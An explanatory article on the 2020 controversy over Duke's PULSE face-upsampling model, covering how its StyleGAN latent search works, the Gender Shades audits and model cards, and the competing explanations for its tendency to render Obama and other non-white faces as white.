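# The 2020 controversy over the PULSE face upsampling model: its racial outputs and the dispute over research conduct

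## Face upsampling and the debate about bias before June 2020

The PULSE controversy was a June 2020 dispute among artificial intelligence researchers over a program from Duke University that turns pixelated faces into sharp ones. On the weekend of 20 June, a user ran a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama through a public demo of the program and posted the result, a high-resolution portrait of a white man, on Twitter. According to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*, PULSE also turned pixelated photographs of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez into images of white women. Researchers disagreed about whether the fault lay in the training photographs, the algorithm or the habits of their field, and within days they were also arguing about how two prominent colleagues, Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru, had conducted themselves in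 the debate.

### Why one pixelated face fits many sharp ones

Upsampling, or super-resolution, produces a high-resolution image that is consistent with a low-resolution one, meaning that shrinking the large image should give back the small one. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) started from faces as small as 16 by 16 pixels and produced faces of 1,024 by 1,024. At this scale factor of 64 in both width and height, each input pixel corresponds to 4,096 output pixels.

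Shrinking an image roughly replaces each block of pixels with its average colour, and many different blocks share an average. Two pixels of brightness 100 and 100, for example, have the same average as two of brightness 50 and 150. A 16 by 16 colour image holds 768 numbers (red, green and blue for each of 256 pixels), while an image 64 times larger in each dimension holds 3,145,728, so the small image supplies 768 equations for more than three million unknowns. Nearly all the solutions are visual noise, but a great many are faces. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the AI artist Mario Klingemann estimated that there were "probably millions" for one pattern of pixels. These faces can differ in skin tone, because a medium-brown patch may be light skin in shadow or darker skin in strong light, and averaging removes much of the detail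 that would distinguish them.

Mathematicians call sharpening a blurry face an ill-posed problem because it has no single right answer. When a program returns one sharp face, most of that face is invented. Before the controversy, Duke Today's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020) reported the Duke team's warning that PULSE could not turn an unrecognisable security-camera picture into an image of the real person.

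Older programs handled the ambiguity by averaging. Their developers trained a neural network on pairs of small and large images and penalised it for each pixel that differed from the original. Menon and colleagues point out that when the penalty is the squared difference, the best possible output is a weighted average of all the realistic images that fit, which for faces is a blur. The blur at least shows where the small image doesn't determine the details, while a sharp output hides this because some rule has already picked one of the many possible faces.

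PULSE picks its faces from the outputs of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn from the same photographs. The first network, the generator, produces images, and the second classifies images as real photographs or generated ones. Training adjusts the generator until the second network can no longer tell the two apart. The Duke team used StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia researchers had trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of photographs from Flickr. PULSE itself involves no training; it searches StyleGAN's outputs for a face that matches the low-resolution input when shrunk.

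A generator turns a list of numbers, 512 of them for StyleGAN, into a face. The search moves through the space of all such lists, called the latent space. A small change in the list makes a small change in the face, so a program can start from a random list and improve it step by step.

Some regions of that space are much more crowded than others. This unevenness gives the model a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each kind of face before taking the input into account. A generator's prior can be estimated by drawing lists at random and counting the kinds of face they produce. If 80 of 100 random faces look white, the prior favors white faces, whatever the proportions in the world or even in the training photographs. The generator's proportions can differ from those in its photographs because GANs sometimes fail to produce kinds of image that their training data contain, a fault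 known as mode collapse. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two faces given the input equal the prior odds multiplied by how much better one of them accounts for the pixels. In upsampling, when both faces shrink to the same pixels, that multiplier is 1, so the odds between them are the same as before the input.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" had at least three meanings in the June argument, and part of the quarrel came from people sliding between them.

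*Dataset bias* is skew in a system's outputs caused by the over- or under-representation of groups in its data. A generator trained on few Black faces will tend to produce few. Representation has to be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can itself disadvantage some groups. The Verge gave the example of a dataset that matched the population of the United Kingdom, which would be mostly white. A system trained on it would do worse on everyone else, even though the dataset reflected the population accurately.

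*Inductive bias* is a neutral technical term for the assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer one answer over others that fit the data equally well. No method can generalise from examples without some. The older upsamplers' pull towards the average is an inductive bias, and so is any preference for the more probable face. That preference sounds neutral but can have racial consequences. Suppose that 80 in every 100 faces that fit an input are white. A program that picks one at random will return a white face about 80 times in 100, while a program that always returns the most probable kind will do so every time. The generator accounts for the 80, and the rule for choosing adds the other 20. People use "algorithmic bias" loosely for any unfair software, but in a narrow sense it means that added skew, which comes from the method's own objective, its search or its choice of one output.

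*Social harm* concerns what happens to people. *Fairlearn* (2023), a paper on an open-source toolkit for checking AI systems, defines fairness-related harms as negative impacts on groups of people, such as those based on race, gender, age or disability. These include unequal quality of service, where a system works less well for one group than for another. Harm can also occur without a technical fault. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, cite a year-long investigation of 100 US police departments which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and to run face-recognition searches on them. Even a perfectly balanced training set would not correct these disparities. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) still describes fairness in vision as a moving target, with no definition that suits all visual tasks.

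In his first comment on the Obama picture, LeCun attributed the racial skew in one model's outputs to its data. Gebru replied that the harms of machine learning could not be reduced to data. Those two claims are compatible, but part of the dispute remains, because Klingemann and others doubted that the data explained even the skew.

### What researchers already knew about race and face systems

*Gender Shades* was the best-known evidence. Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, audited three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They first examined two existing benchmarks and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which was created by the US government, and 86.2% of Adience. A high overall score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on people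 with darker skin.

So they built their own, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries whose parliaments had high proportions of women and whose populations lay at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. They sorted the faces by skin type and not by race, because racial categories shift between countries and people within one category can look very different. A dermatologist made the final call on each face, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The tests took place in April and May 2017, and Buolamwini and Gebru reported these error rates:

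| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A vendor could have used the first column to advertise a program that is right about nine times in ten, even though the errors fell almost entirely on some groups. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the set but accounted for well over half of each program's errors. Skin colour alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

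The European portraits were sharper, which could have explained the gaps, so Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African members separately. Their photographs were of comparable resolution and covered the widest range of skin types. The gaps remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women.

The auditors could not trace the cause of the unequal performance they found, because none of the companies' descriptions mentioned the training data. They conjectured that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that the training photographs lacked. The task they audited was easier to score than upsampling, because each portrait had a label to check the answer against, whereas a pixelated face could have come from many different originals.

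In 2019 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji published a second audit, which included Amazon's Rekognition. According to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, the audit found that the software was almost flawless on light-skinned people but mistook darker-skinned women for men.

Gebru and Raji were also among the nine co-authors of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a remedy and was presented at a conference in January 2019. They asked developers to publish a one- or two-page "model card" with every trained model. The card gives the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, the data used to test it, the results for each relevant group, and any caveats. They complained that systematic errors had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. They compared this with car safety, where crash-test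 dummies with typical female proportions were introduced only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted the cards to report results for combinations of groups, drawing on a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so the judges saw no discrimination against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Similarly, separate error rates for women and for people with darker skin can hide a higher error rate for women with darker skin.

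In the spring of 2020, model cards were still a voluntary practice, and the PULSE team added one to its paper only after the demo had drawn criticism. Model cards later became widespread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them.

### June 2020

By then Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, first author of the model cards paper, and had co-founded the group Black in AI. LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and president of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. He had also won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* notes that he aired political views on social media more than most of his peers and had feuded with colleagues there before.

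People were already debating whether better data would be enough to fix bias in AI. Earlier in 2020, the Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin argued in her ICLR keynote that technical skill without an understanding of history and society makes for shallow learning. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, took the other side in mid-June, telling VentureBeat that bias in AI is generally the result of biased data. LeCun wrote much the same about PULSE a little over a week later.

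The United States was in the middle of mass protests over the death of George Floyd, a Black man who died on 25 May after a white Minneapolis police officer pressed a knee into his neck for several minutes. Face recognition became one of the targets because police forces used it and people had heard that it worked worst on women and people of colour. On 8 June IBM told members of Congress in a letter that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) quotes the letter, which condemned the technology's use for those purposes. Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year halt to police use. On 11 June Microsoft announced that it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it, though *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*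 (Vanian, 2020) reported that it was not selling to them at the time.

It is hard to say how much the audits contributed to these decisions. VentureBeat credited *Gender Shades* with a major role in all three. But Amazon never accepted that Rekognition was racially biased, and OPB reported in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company did not explain why it was acting then. The protests more likely explain the timing, since the audits had been public for a year or more, though the audits did supply the figures that critics used.

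CVPR, one of the largest conferences on computer vision, met online from 14 to 19 June. Gebru and Emily Denton ran a tutorial there, which AIhub's *Tutorial on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computer vision* (2020) linked to the companies' announcements. It had three parts: who benefits from computer vision in practice and who is harmed, the ethics of data, and how researchers might work more responsibly. Gebru acknowledged that many colleagues now saw the need for more diverse datasets, but complained that they treated this as the whole of ethics and ignored social and structural problems. "Fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math," she said. The organisers of CVPR later called the tutorial "required viewing for us all".

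The Duke team presented PULSE at the same conference. On 19 June, the conference's last day, a tweet announced a notebook that let people try the method on faces they chose. The Gradient dates the controversy from that tweet.

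## How PULSE turns a few pixels into a face, and how it was tested

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, led the team that built PULSE. The two lead authors, Sachit Menon and Alex Damian, were undergraduates in Duke's class of 2020. With Shijia Hu and Nikhil Ravi, they posted their paper in March 2020, three months before the Obama picture. The team based PULSE's design on their explanation of why earlier programs produced blurry faces.

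### Why minimising squared error produces a blur

A pixel at the edge of a lock of hair might have a brightness of 40 in half of the faces that fit the input and 200 in the other half, on a scale where 0 is black and 255 is white. A network that guesses 40 is right half the time and wrong by 160 the other half, so its average squared error is 12,800. If it guesses 120, it is always wrong by 80, and the average squared error falls to 6,400, the lowest any guess can achieve. Training to reduce this error therefore pushes the network towards a mid-grey that appears in none of the possible faces, and the same thing happens at every pixel where those faces differ.

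Over a whole image, this produces a blurry average of all the faces that fit, weighted by how often each occurs in the data. Menon and colleagues conclude that no change to the network's architecture can remove the blur, because the blurred image is the correct answer to the problem the network was given.

The older method isn't neutral either, because its average gives more weight to more common faces. If four fifths of the fitting faces had the light value in the example, the best guess would be 168, much nearer to the majority's 200. An averaging program trained mostly on white faces would also lean towards their features, though the blur would make this harder to notice.

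Some researchers had tried to sharpen the average by adding a second penalty for outputs that a GAN's classifier network could identify as generated. FSRGAN, the leading face upsampler of this kind, could enlarge a face eightfold, to 128 by 128 pixels. Menon and colleagues regarded this approach as a compromise that moved the average part of the way towards a realistic face but still smudged hair and skin.

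### What PULSE searches for

PULSE avoids the average by searching only among sharp faces. Call the small input image I and the shrinking operation DS. If G(z) is the face that StyleGAN makes from a list of numbers z, PULSE looks for a z such that

‖DS(G(z)) − I‖² ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the downscaling loss. To calculate it, the program shrinks the candidate face, subtracts the input from it pixel by pixel, and adds up the squared differences. (The paper also allows powers other than the square.) The team shrank the faces with bicubic interpolation, a standard technique that makes each pixel in the small image a weighted average of nearby pixels in the large one.

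The paper's tests used a tolerance ε of 0.001. If ε limits the average squared difference per colour value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the shrunken face can typically differ from the input by about 0.03, or 8 steps out of 255. The eye would hardly notice this difference at 16 by 16 pixels.

PULSE searches only the faces that StyleGAN can generate, using them as a stand-in for all realistic faces. Menon and colleagues point out that a solution must exist, because the original photograph is itself a realistic face that shrinks to the input, but this is true only of the full set of realistic faces. If StyleGAN can't generate anything close to the original, the search will either return some other face that fits or fail. The method therefore depends on how well StyleGAN's outputs cover the people whose pictures it receives.

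The team chose StyleGAN for the quality of its images, but the search works with any generator whose output changes smoothly as its input numbers change. Someone who suspected that StyleGAN caused a skew could therefore replace it and keep the rest of the method.

### The search on a sphere

A generator makes realistic faces only from lists that resemble the ones it received in training, so the search has to stay among those. Suppose each list consists of 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The list's squared length as a vector is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so its length is close to the square root of 512, about 22.6. Nearly every random list has a length between 20 and 25.

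The single most probable list is all zeros, but a random draw practically never lands near it because there is very little space near zero and much more further out. In d dimensions, almost all the probability lies close to the surface of a sphere of radius √d, which Menon and colleagues compare to a soap bubble.

In 2017, Ashish Bora and colleagues published an earlier search method that added a penalty for improbable lists. With a Gaussian distribution, this amounts to a penalty on distance from zero, which pulls the search away from the region where the generator works well. PULSE instead confines the search to the surface of the sphere.

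The procedure is called projected gradient descent. PULSE picks a random point on the sphere, runs it through StyleGAN, shrinks the resulting face and calculates the loss. It then uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the list would reduce the loss fastest, and takes a step that way. The step moves the list slightly off the sphere, so the program rescales it to put it back on the sphere before repeating the cycle. Menon and colleagues used 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.4, which controls the size of each step. One face took about five seconds on a single graphics processor.

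Every point on the sphere is equally probable, so the search has no term that explicitly favors more common kinds of face. The generator's prior affects the results through how much of the sphere each kind of face occupies. If white faces occupy most of it, most random starting points will produce white faces, and a search that makes small improvements is likely to end near its start, at a face that matches the low-resolution image. Posterior sampling instead draws from all the matching faces in proportion to their probability, and PULSE's outputs are not guaranteed to follow those proportions.

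### Eighteen lists instead of one

Menon and colleagues found that searching over a single list of 512 numbers was not flexible enough to yield faces that shrank correctly. StyleGAN first converts its random list into a second list of the same length, using a part called the mapping network. It then sends a copy of this second list to each of 18 layers, which build up the face from coarse to fine, with two layers for each resolution from 4 by 4 up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

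They therefore allowed the 18 copies to differ from one another. The numbers for an enlargement from 16 by 16 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels suggest why this helped:

| Quantity | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Colour values in the input (16 × 16 × 3) | 768 |
| One StyleGAN list | 512 |
| Eighteen separate lists | 9,216 |
| Colour values in the output (1,024 × 1,024 × 3) | 3,145,728 |

With one list, the program can adjust only 512 numbers to match 768 values, so it will usually fail to match them all closely. With 18 lists, it has 12 adjustable numbers for each value.

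The extra freedom has a cost. StyleGAN's training covered only a small part of this larger space, and outside that part its output may not look like a face at all. The team's answer was a second penalty, the geodesic cross loss, which keeps the lists similar:

GEOCROSS = Σ θ(vᵢ, vⱼ)², summed over all pairs i < j

Here θ is the angle between two of the lists, treated as directions from the centre of the sphere. Eighteen lists make 153 pairs. The penalty is 0 if all the lists are identical and about 4.7 if every pair is 10 degrees apart. Random directions in 512 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, which gives a penalty of about 378.

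*PULSE.py* (2020), a copy of the team's code on the Chinese hosting site Gitee, draws the 18 lists independently unless the user asks for identical copies, so the search begins with a high penalty. It then has to bring the lists together while bringing the face closer to the input.

The code also replaces the mapping network with a simpler approximation. It passes a million random lists through the network, undoes a final distortion, and records the mean and spread of each of the 512 resulting numbers. Treating the numbers separately loses any tendency for them to vary together. Because of this approximation and the loosened lists, a random starting face in PULSE is not quite a random StyleGAN face, so a count of the faces that StyleGAN produces by itself is good but imperfect evidence about the faces that PULSE starts from.

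StyleGAN also takes random noise at every layer, which it uses for details such as individual hairs. For the images in the paper, the team let the search adjust the first five to seven of these noise inputs, which affect the shape of the face, and kept the others fixed. A user can redraw the noise to vary the fine detail, or restart the search from another random point to get a visibly different person. Menon and colleagues presented this variety as an advantage, and their paper includes a figure of distinct-looking faces that all shrink to the same small image.

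### No reward for resembling the real person

The downscaling loss compares the candidate with the small image, while the sphere and the cross loss keep the candidate realistic. The search doesn't use the original photograph, so it can't distinguish the right person from a stranger if both faces match the 768 input values and look like plausible StyleGAN outputs.

The team made this choice deliberately. Earlier researchers had defined a correct output as one close to the original, but Menon and colleagues redefined it as one that matches the input when shrunk. The scores below show the effect. All columns except the last are for 16 by 16 faces enlarged to 128 by 128, and the last is for enlargements to 1,024 by 1,024. Lower NIQE scores are better.

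| Method | Raters' score (1 to 5) | PSNR | SSIM | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 3.74 | – | – | 3.90 |
| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 | 0.55 | 2.47 |
| FSRGAN | 2.92 | 24.55 | 0.66 | – |
| FSRNet | 2.77 | 25.93 | 0.74 | – |
| Bicubic enlargement | 1.34 | 23.40 | 0.63 | 7.06 |
| Repeated pixels | 1.01 | 21.78 | 0.51 | 12.48 |

PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares an output with the original pixel by pixel, on a logarithmic scale where higher means closer. PULSE scored 1.39 points below plain bicubic enlargement, which smooths between pixels without any knowledge of faces. That gap corresponds to about 38% more squared error. PULSE also scored below bicubic enlargement on SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark. It barely beat the crudest method, which repeats each pixel as a block.

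Menon and colleagues put these two measures in an appendix and wrote that they had no meaningful implications for the work, since PULSE isn't designed to optimise them. Their argument is reasonable, because PSNR penalises a sharp hair slightly out of place more than a smudge, so a low score doesn't prove that an output shows a different person. But these were the only figures in the paper that compared the outputs with the originals, and they gave readers no reason to expect the two to look alike.

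### The original tests

In the main test, 40 people scored how good the images looked, from 1 to 5, after seeing 20 examples each of the worst grade (enlarged blocks) and the best (high-quality photographs). The paper reports 240 images, while Duke Today reports 1,440, which would fit 240 faces in six versions each. One of the six versions was the original photograph, so PULSE was compared with four other methods, not the five that the university reported.

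PULSE's score of 3.60 was well above FSRGAN's 2.92 and close to the photographs' 3.74. The photographs scored below 5 because some had visible flaws. All the differences were statistically significant, including the small one between PULSE and the photographs.

This result is strong evidence of visual quality, especially since the rivals had an advantage. The team had trained them on CelebA HQ, the collection of high-resolution celebrity photographs from which the test images came, whereas StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ. When trained on FFHQ instead, the rivals produced blurred and distorted faces on the test set.

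The older face upsamplers could not compete at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the team used NIQE, an automatic measure that estimates how natural an image looks from its statistics, without comparing it to an original. PULSE scored better than the real photographs, which was possible only because NIQE does not measure whether a generated face belongs to the right person.

The team also added noise or motion blur to some of the small images before running PULSE. When scaled down, the resulting faces were close to the small images before the damage, which Menon and colleagues counted as a strength. They explained that the search can return only realistic faces, so it finds the clean face that best fits the noisy input. If StyleGAN can't produce a particular real face, the search should treat that face's unusual features much as it treats noise, and return the nearest face StyleGAN can produce.

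### Why the tests could not reveal a racial skew

PULSE found a matching face for every input from CelebA HQ, a dataset that was almost 90% white. Menon and colleagues reported both figures in the model card they added after the controversy.

The test included so few people who were not white that even a severe problem with their faces would have had little effect on the averages. For example, if they made up a tenth of the test and the raters had taken a full point off every output for them, PULSE's score would have dropped from 3.60 to 3.50, still far ahead of FSRGAN. The original paper gave no separate results by race or skin tone that might have exposed such a difference.

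A balanced dataset alone would not have revealed the skew, because none of the headline measures isolated a change of race. Raters graded the quality of each image, so a sharp picture of a white man would get a high grade regardless of who was in the input. NIQE is computed without the original. The failure rate measures only how often the search fails to find a matching face, so a white face that matched the pixelated photo of Obama when shrunk would count as a success. PSNR and SSIM do use the original, but their scores combine any change of race with changes in hair, wrinkles and background. To find the skew, the team would have needed to label race or skin tone in both the inputs and the outputs and compare the two.

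Researchers on face upsampling did not usually do this. In *Face Hallucination Revisited* (2018), Grm, Pernuš and colleagues studied "dataset bias" in such programs and cited the finding that commercial gender classifiers did worse on people with darker skin, but in their own experiments they varied the blur and noise in the images. They trained five upsamplers on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, all shrunk in the same way, and found that the programs worked well only on images with similar blur and noise to the training images. At the highest levels of both, plain bicubic enlargement did better. PULSE avoids much of this problem because it never trains on shrunken images, and its tests with damaged inputs addressed it directly. By the standards of the field, the PULSE team had checked for a form of dataset bias, though one that concerned cameras and compression more than people.

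The conference version of the paper has the same objective, search settings and tests as the March preprint. In it, Menon and colleagues raise the concern that a GAN may not cover the full range of faces, but say they saw no practical sign of this in their experiments, which was weak reassurance given the test set. Their July 2020 revision added a section on bias and left the method and scores unchanged. In the revision, they conceded that bias might explain why they had seen no sign of the problem, and acknowledged "significant limitations" on natural images beyond the standard benchmark.

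### What Duke told the public

Duke Today announced PULSE in June 2020 as a system that could increase the resolution of any image up to 64 times, compared with eight times for earlier methods used on faces. Rudin said nobody had made super-resolution images with so much detail at this resolution before. Menon suggested the technique could in theory sharpen images of almost anything, with uses in medicine, microscopy, astronomy and satellite imagery. The paper's tests covered only faces. In medicine, a plausible but invented detail could be mistaken for a real finding.

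Duke was more careful about identification in this announcement than it had been before. Duke Today (2018) had compared an earlier Duke upsampling system to the "enhance" button that detectives in Hollywood crime dramas use to identify killers from grainy footage. In the 2020 release, Duke included the team's warning about security-camera pictures, but wrote in a caption that the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person". This understated the problem, because the method places no limit on how far a portrait can differ from the real face, provided that their shrunken versions match.

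The release invited readers to upload their own images to a Duke website. Menon and colleagues had also created a public code repository on 20 May, according to their project listing. In the instructions there, they named CelebA HQ as their test set but added that "in our experience PULSE works with any picture of a realistic face", a broader claim than the published tests supported.

Menon and colleagues later acknowledged another weakness in the first public code. When a search found no face that met the tolerance, the program returned its best attempt without reporting that it had failed. Some faces that early users saw may therefore have missed even PULSE's own standard of correctness. According to Gitee's copy of the code, Damian added a cutoff on 20 June, the weekend the Obama picture spread.

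## The Obama output and the argument over its cause, 19 to 24 June 2020

The Duke team's code required an Nvidia graphics card and took some effort to install. On 19 June 2020 Denis Malimonov, a programmer who posts on Twitter as Bomze, released Face Depixelizer, a notebook that let people run the method from a web browser. According to The Verge, some of them used PULSE to see what the heroes of the old video games Doom and Wolfenstein 3D would look like in high resolution. Those faces had no sharp originals to compare the results with.

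On 20 June a user called Chicken3gg posted the pixelated Obama beside PULSE's output, with three thinking-face emoji and no other comment. The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) described the output as a man with white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine-learning researcher who runs the teaching site Altdeep, told Vice that the substitution was more poignant because viewers could tell who was in the blurred picture. They would have had nothing to compare the sharp face with if the pixelated picture had shown a stranger.

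Ness also responded to suspicions that the picture was a hoax. The same day, he wrote that he had the code working on his own computer and posted its outputs for himself and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Both came out looking white. VentureBeat later listed outputs that showed Samuel L. Jackson with blond hair and Muhammad Ali as white. Menon, who is Indian, told The Register that when the team ran PULSE on him it sometimes worked but often made him white.

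Malimonov told Vice that the tool could not restore a real photograph. "This neural network is only trying to guess how a person should look," he said. That was true, but it did not explain why so many of the guesses looked white.

Brad Wyble, an associate professor at Penn State, wrote that the Obama picture "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI". LeCun answered on 21 June that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He said this one made everyone look white because its network was trained on FFHQ, which mainly contains pictures of white people. Train the same system on a dataset from Senegal, he wrote, "and everyone will look African". When someone asked why he had posted this, he replied that people should know the cause of the problem so that they could fix it. He had made a similar point in 2019, when he tweeted a link to a New York Times article on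 why this kind of bias is easier to fix than bias in people. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, reproduces the tweet.

Gebru objected to LeCun's framing within hours, and the quarrel over how the two argued soon drew more attention than the technical question. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), a paper from the following month, describes hundreds of people joining in over the next few days, in a field that disagreed about what bias was and what to do about it. Several of them proposed causes LeCun had left out.

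### The training photographs

At first the Duke team roughly agreed with LeCun. In a note on their GitHub page, Menon and colleagues acknowledged that PULSE seemed to produce white faces much more often than others. They thought the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset StyleGAN was trained on", and cited an April 2020 study in which Joni Salminen and colleagues classified faces generated by StyleGAN as 72.6% white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. The Duke team said there could also be other factors they were unaware of, and that they had contacted Nvidia, which created both StyleGAN and FFHQ.

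The Obama output is fairly unsurprising given these figures, in which white faces outnumber Black ones by about seven to one. If PULSE drew faces in proportion to their probability given the input, a Black face would have to be seven times as likely as a white one to match Obama's pixels for the two outputs to be equally likely. Darker skin is more likely to match medium-brown pixels, but a white face in shadow can match them too. Eye colour hardly affects the match, because an iris covers less than one pixel in a 16 by 16 picture of a face.

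The same figures don't support LeCun's word "everyone". Even if the input gave no clue to race, a method that drew faces in StyleGAN's proportions would return a white face only about 73 times in 100. If PULSE returned a white face every time, something else would have to account for the rest. Menon's experience with his own photograph suggests that it did not do so for every photograph.

LeCun was probably right, in his Senegalese example, that changing the training data would change the output. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) later found that several upsamplers, including PULSE, matched the original faces better across all races when their training data were balanced. But the example is only loosely comparable to FFHQ. A generator trained only on Senegalese faces can't produce any others, whereas StyleGAN could produce Black faces and did so about a tenth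 of the time. The example therefore can't explain why PULSE failed to return a Black face for Obama.

In *Import AI 202*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark (2020) also raised the practical difficulty that far fewer datasets portray people from Senegal than people from other parts of the world. Anyone following LeCun's advice would therefore first have to collect the photographs.

### Mode collapse in the generator

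Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, then a doctoral student in AI, and Tom White suspected mode collapse, meaning that StyleGAN failed to reproduce some of the variety in its training photographs, the FFHQ dataset. Fabian Offert reported their view in Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, adding that FFHQ was more diverse than PULSE's results suggested.

*Imperfect ImaGANation*, a paper from January 2020, explains how it could affect minorities in particular. A generator improves only through the judgements of the GAN's second network. If few of the generator's random lists lead to, say, a Black woman's face, the second network rarely judges such a face, and training does little to improve these faces or keep the generator producing them. A GAN trained mostly on white, male faces may therefore produce an even smaller share of other faces than its training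 data contain. To test this, the researchers collected photographs of US engineering professors, a group skewed by both race and gender.

Mode collapse partly supports both sides of the June argument, because the skew begins in the photographs and the training method increases it. Balancing the data or changing the method might therefore help.

In StyleGAN's case, the collapse can't have been total, because Salminen's team found Black faces among its outputs, but it could have been partial. For example, the generator might have produced many young Black women but hardly any Black men with short greying hair, so the search would have had few faces close to Obama's to find. Checking this would require labelling FFHQ and StyleGAN's outputs by the same rules and comparing them. VentureBeat mentioned an analysis of part of FFHQ that had found far more white men and women than Black women. That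 confirms a skew in the photographs but doesn't show whether StyleGAN added to it.

### Klingemann's other starting points

Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search method. On 21 June he posted more varied faces that he had made from the pixelated image of Obama, and said he had got them just by starting the search from different random places in the latent space. He told The Verge that he had used the same concept and the same StyleGAN model as PULSE but a different search method. Clark quoted him as saying that StyleGAN was "perfectly capable of producing diverse faces", and he faulted the Duke algorithm for failing to capture them.

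Klingemann's trial showed that StyleGAN could produce non-white faces matching the Obama pixels, which refutes one version of the data explanation. It explains much less about why PULSE returned a white face. PULSE also starts from a random point, and Menon and colleagues had recommended restarting it to get different people. A result posted after one run of the demo is therefore a single sample, whereas Klingemann had several.

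Running the search from several starts would produce more variety even if the search itself added no bias. If each start had a 10.1% chance of ending in a Black face, which is StyleGAN's own rate, regardless of the input, ten starts would yield at least one Black face about two times in three, and twenty starts would do so 88% of the time. Klingemann's varied faces would therefore also be expected under the data explanation.

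His method may also have searched more freely than PULSE. Clark advised readers to take the result "with a grain of salt" because the components were not exactly the same. The difference could matter a lot, because in 2019 Rameen Abdal and colleagues had shown that an unrestricted search over StyleGAN's 18 lists can make this generator of human faces reproduce a cat. Such a search can find nearly any face, including many that StyleGAN would hardly ever generate by itself. PULSE's method removed most of this freedom to keep its faces realistic.

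Klingemann wasn't sure that his results were an improvement, and Offert called them only "marginally better". The search could still have added to the skew. A run that starts at a white face can lower the downscaling loss by darkening the light on it, which may be easier than changing its features. If so, PULSE would produce white faces more often than their share of the matching faces would predict. Testing this requires running PULSE many times on the same inputs and comparing the proportion of white faces in the results with that share. Menon and colleagues later reported that extra random starts had made no difference, and *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) compared PULSE directly with posterior sampling.

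### Average error and median error

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another machine-learning researcher, tried to show that the choice of loss function could produce racial bias even with representative data. He wrote on 21 June that if the system were trained on the whole American population with an L2 loss, almost everyone would look white, while with an L1 loss "more people might look black".

The older upsamplers minimised an L2 loss, which is the squared error, and the best single answer under that loss is the mean. An L1 loss penalises the absolute size of each error, and its best single answer is the median. El Mhamdi was right that the mean and median can differ on the same data.

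Suppose skin tone runs from 0 for the darkest to 1 for the lightest, and 87% of people have a tone of 0.8 while the other 13% have a tone of 0.3. The mean is 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.735. The median is lighter, at 0.8, because more than half of the people have that tone.

| One answer for everyone | Average squared error (L2) | Average absolute error (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.735, the mean | 0.0283 | 0.1131 |
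| 0.8, the median | 0.0325 | 0.0650 |

The L2 loss yields a slightly darker answer than the majority's tone, while the L1 loss yields the majority's tone exactly. This is the reverse of El Mhamdi's claim. The gap between the two answers widens as the minority grows. If 49% of people had the darker tone, the mean would fall to 0.555 but the median would still be 0.8, because under an L1 loss a group that makes up less than half of this population has no influence on the answer.

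His claim does hold for some inputs. An upsampler produces a separate output for each small image, so what matters is the mix of faces that could have produced that image. If 60% of those faces had the darker tone, the mean would be 0.5 and the median 0.3, and the L1 loss would give the darker result. But this requires most of the matching faces to be darker, which is less likely with a mostly white dataset.

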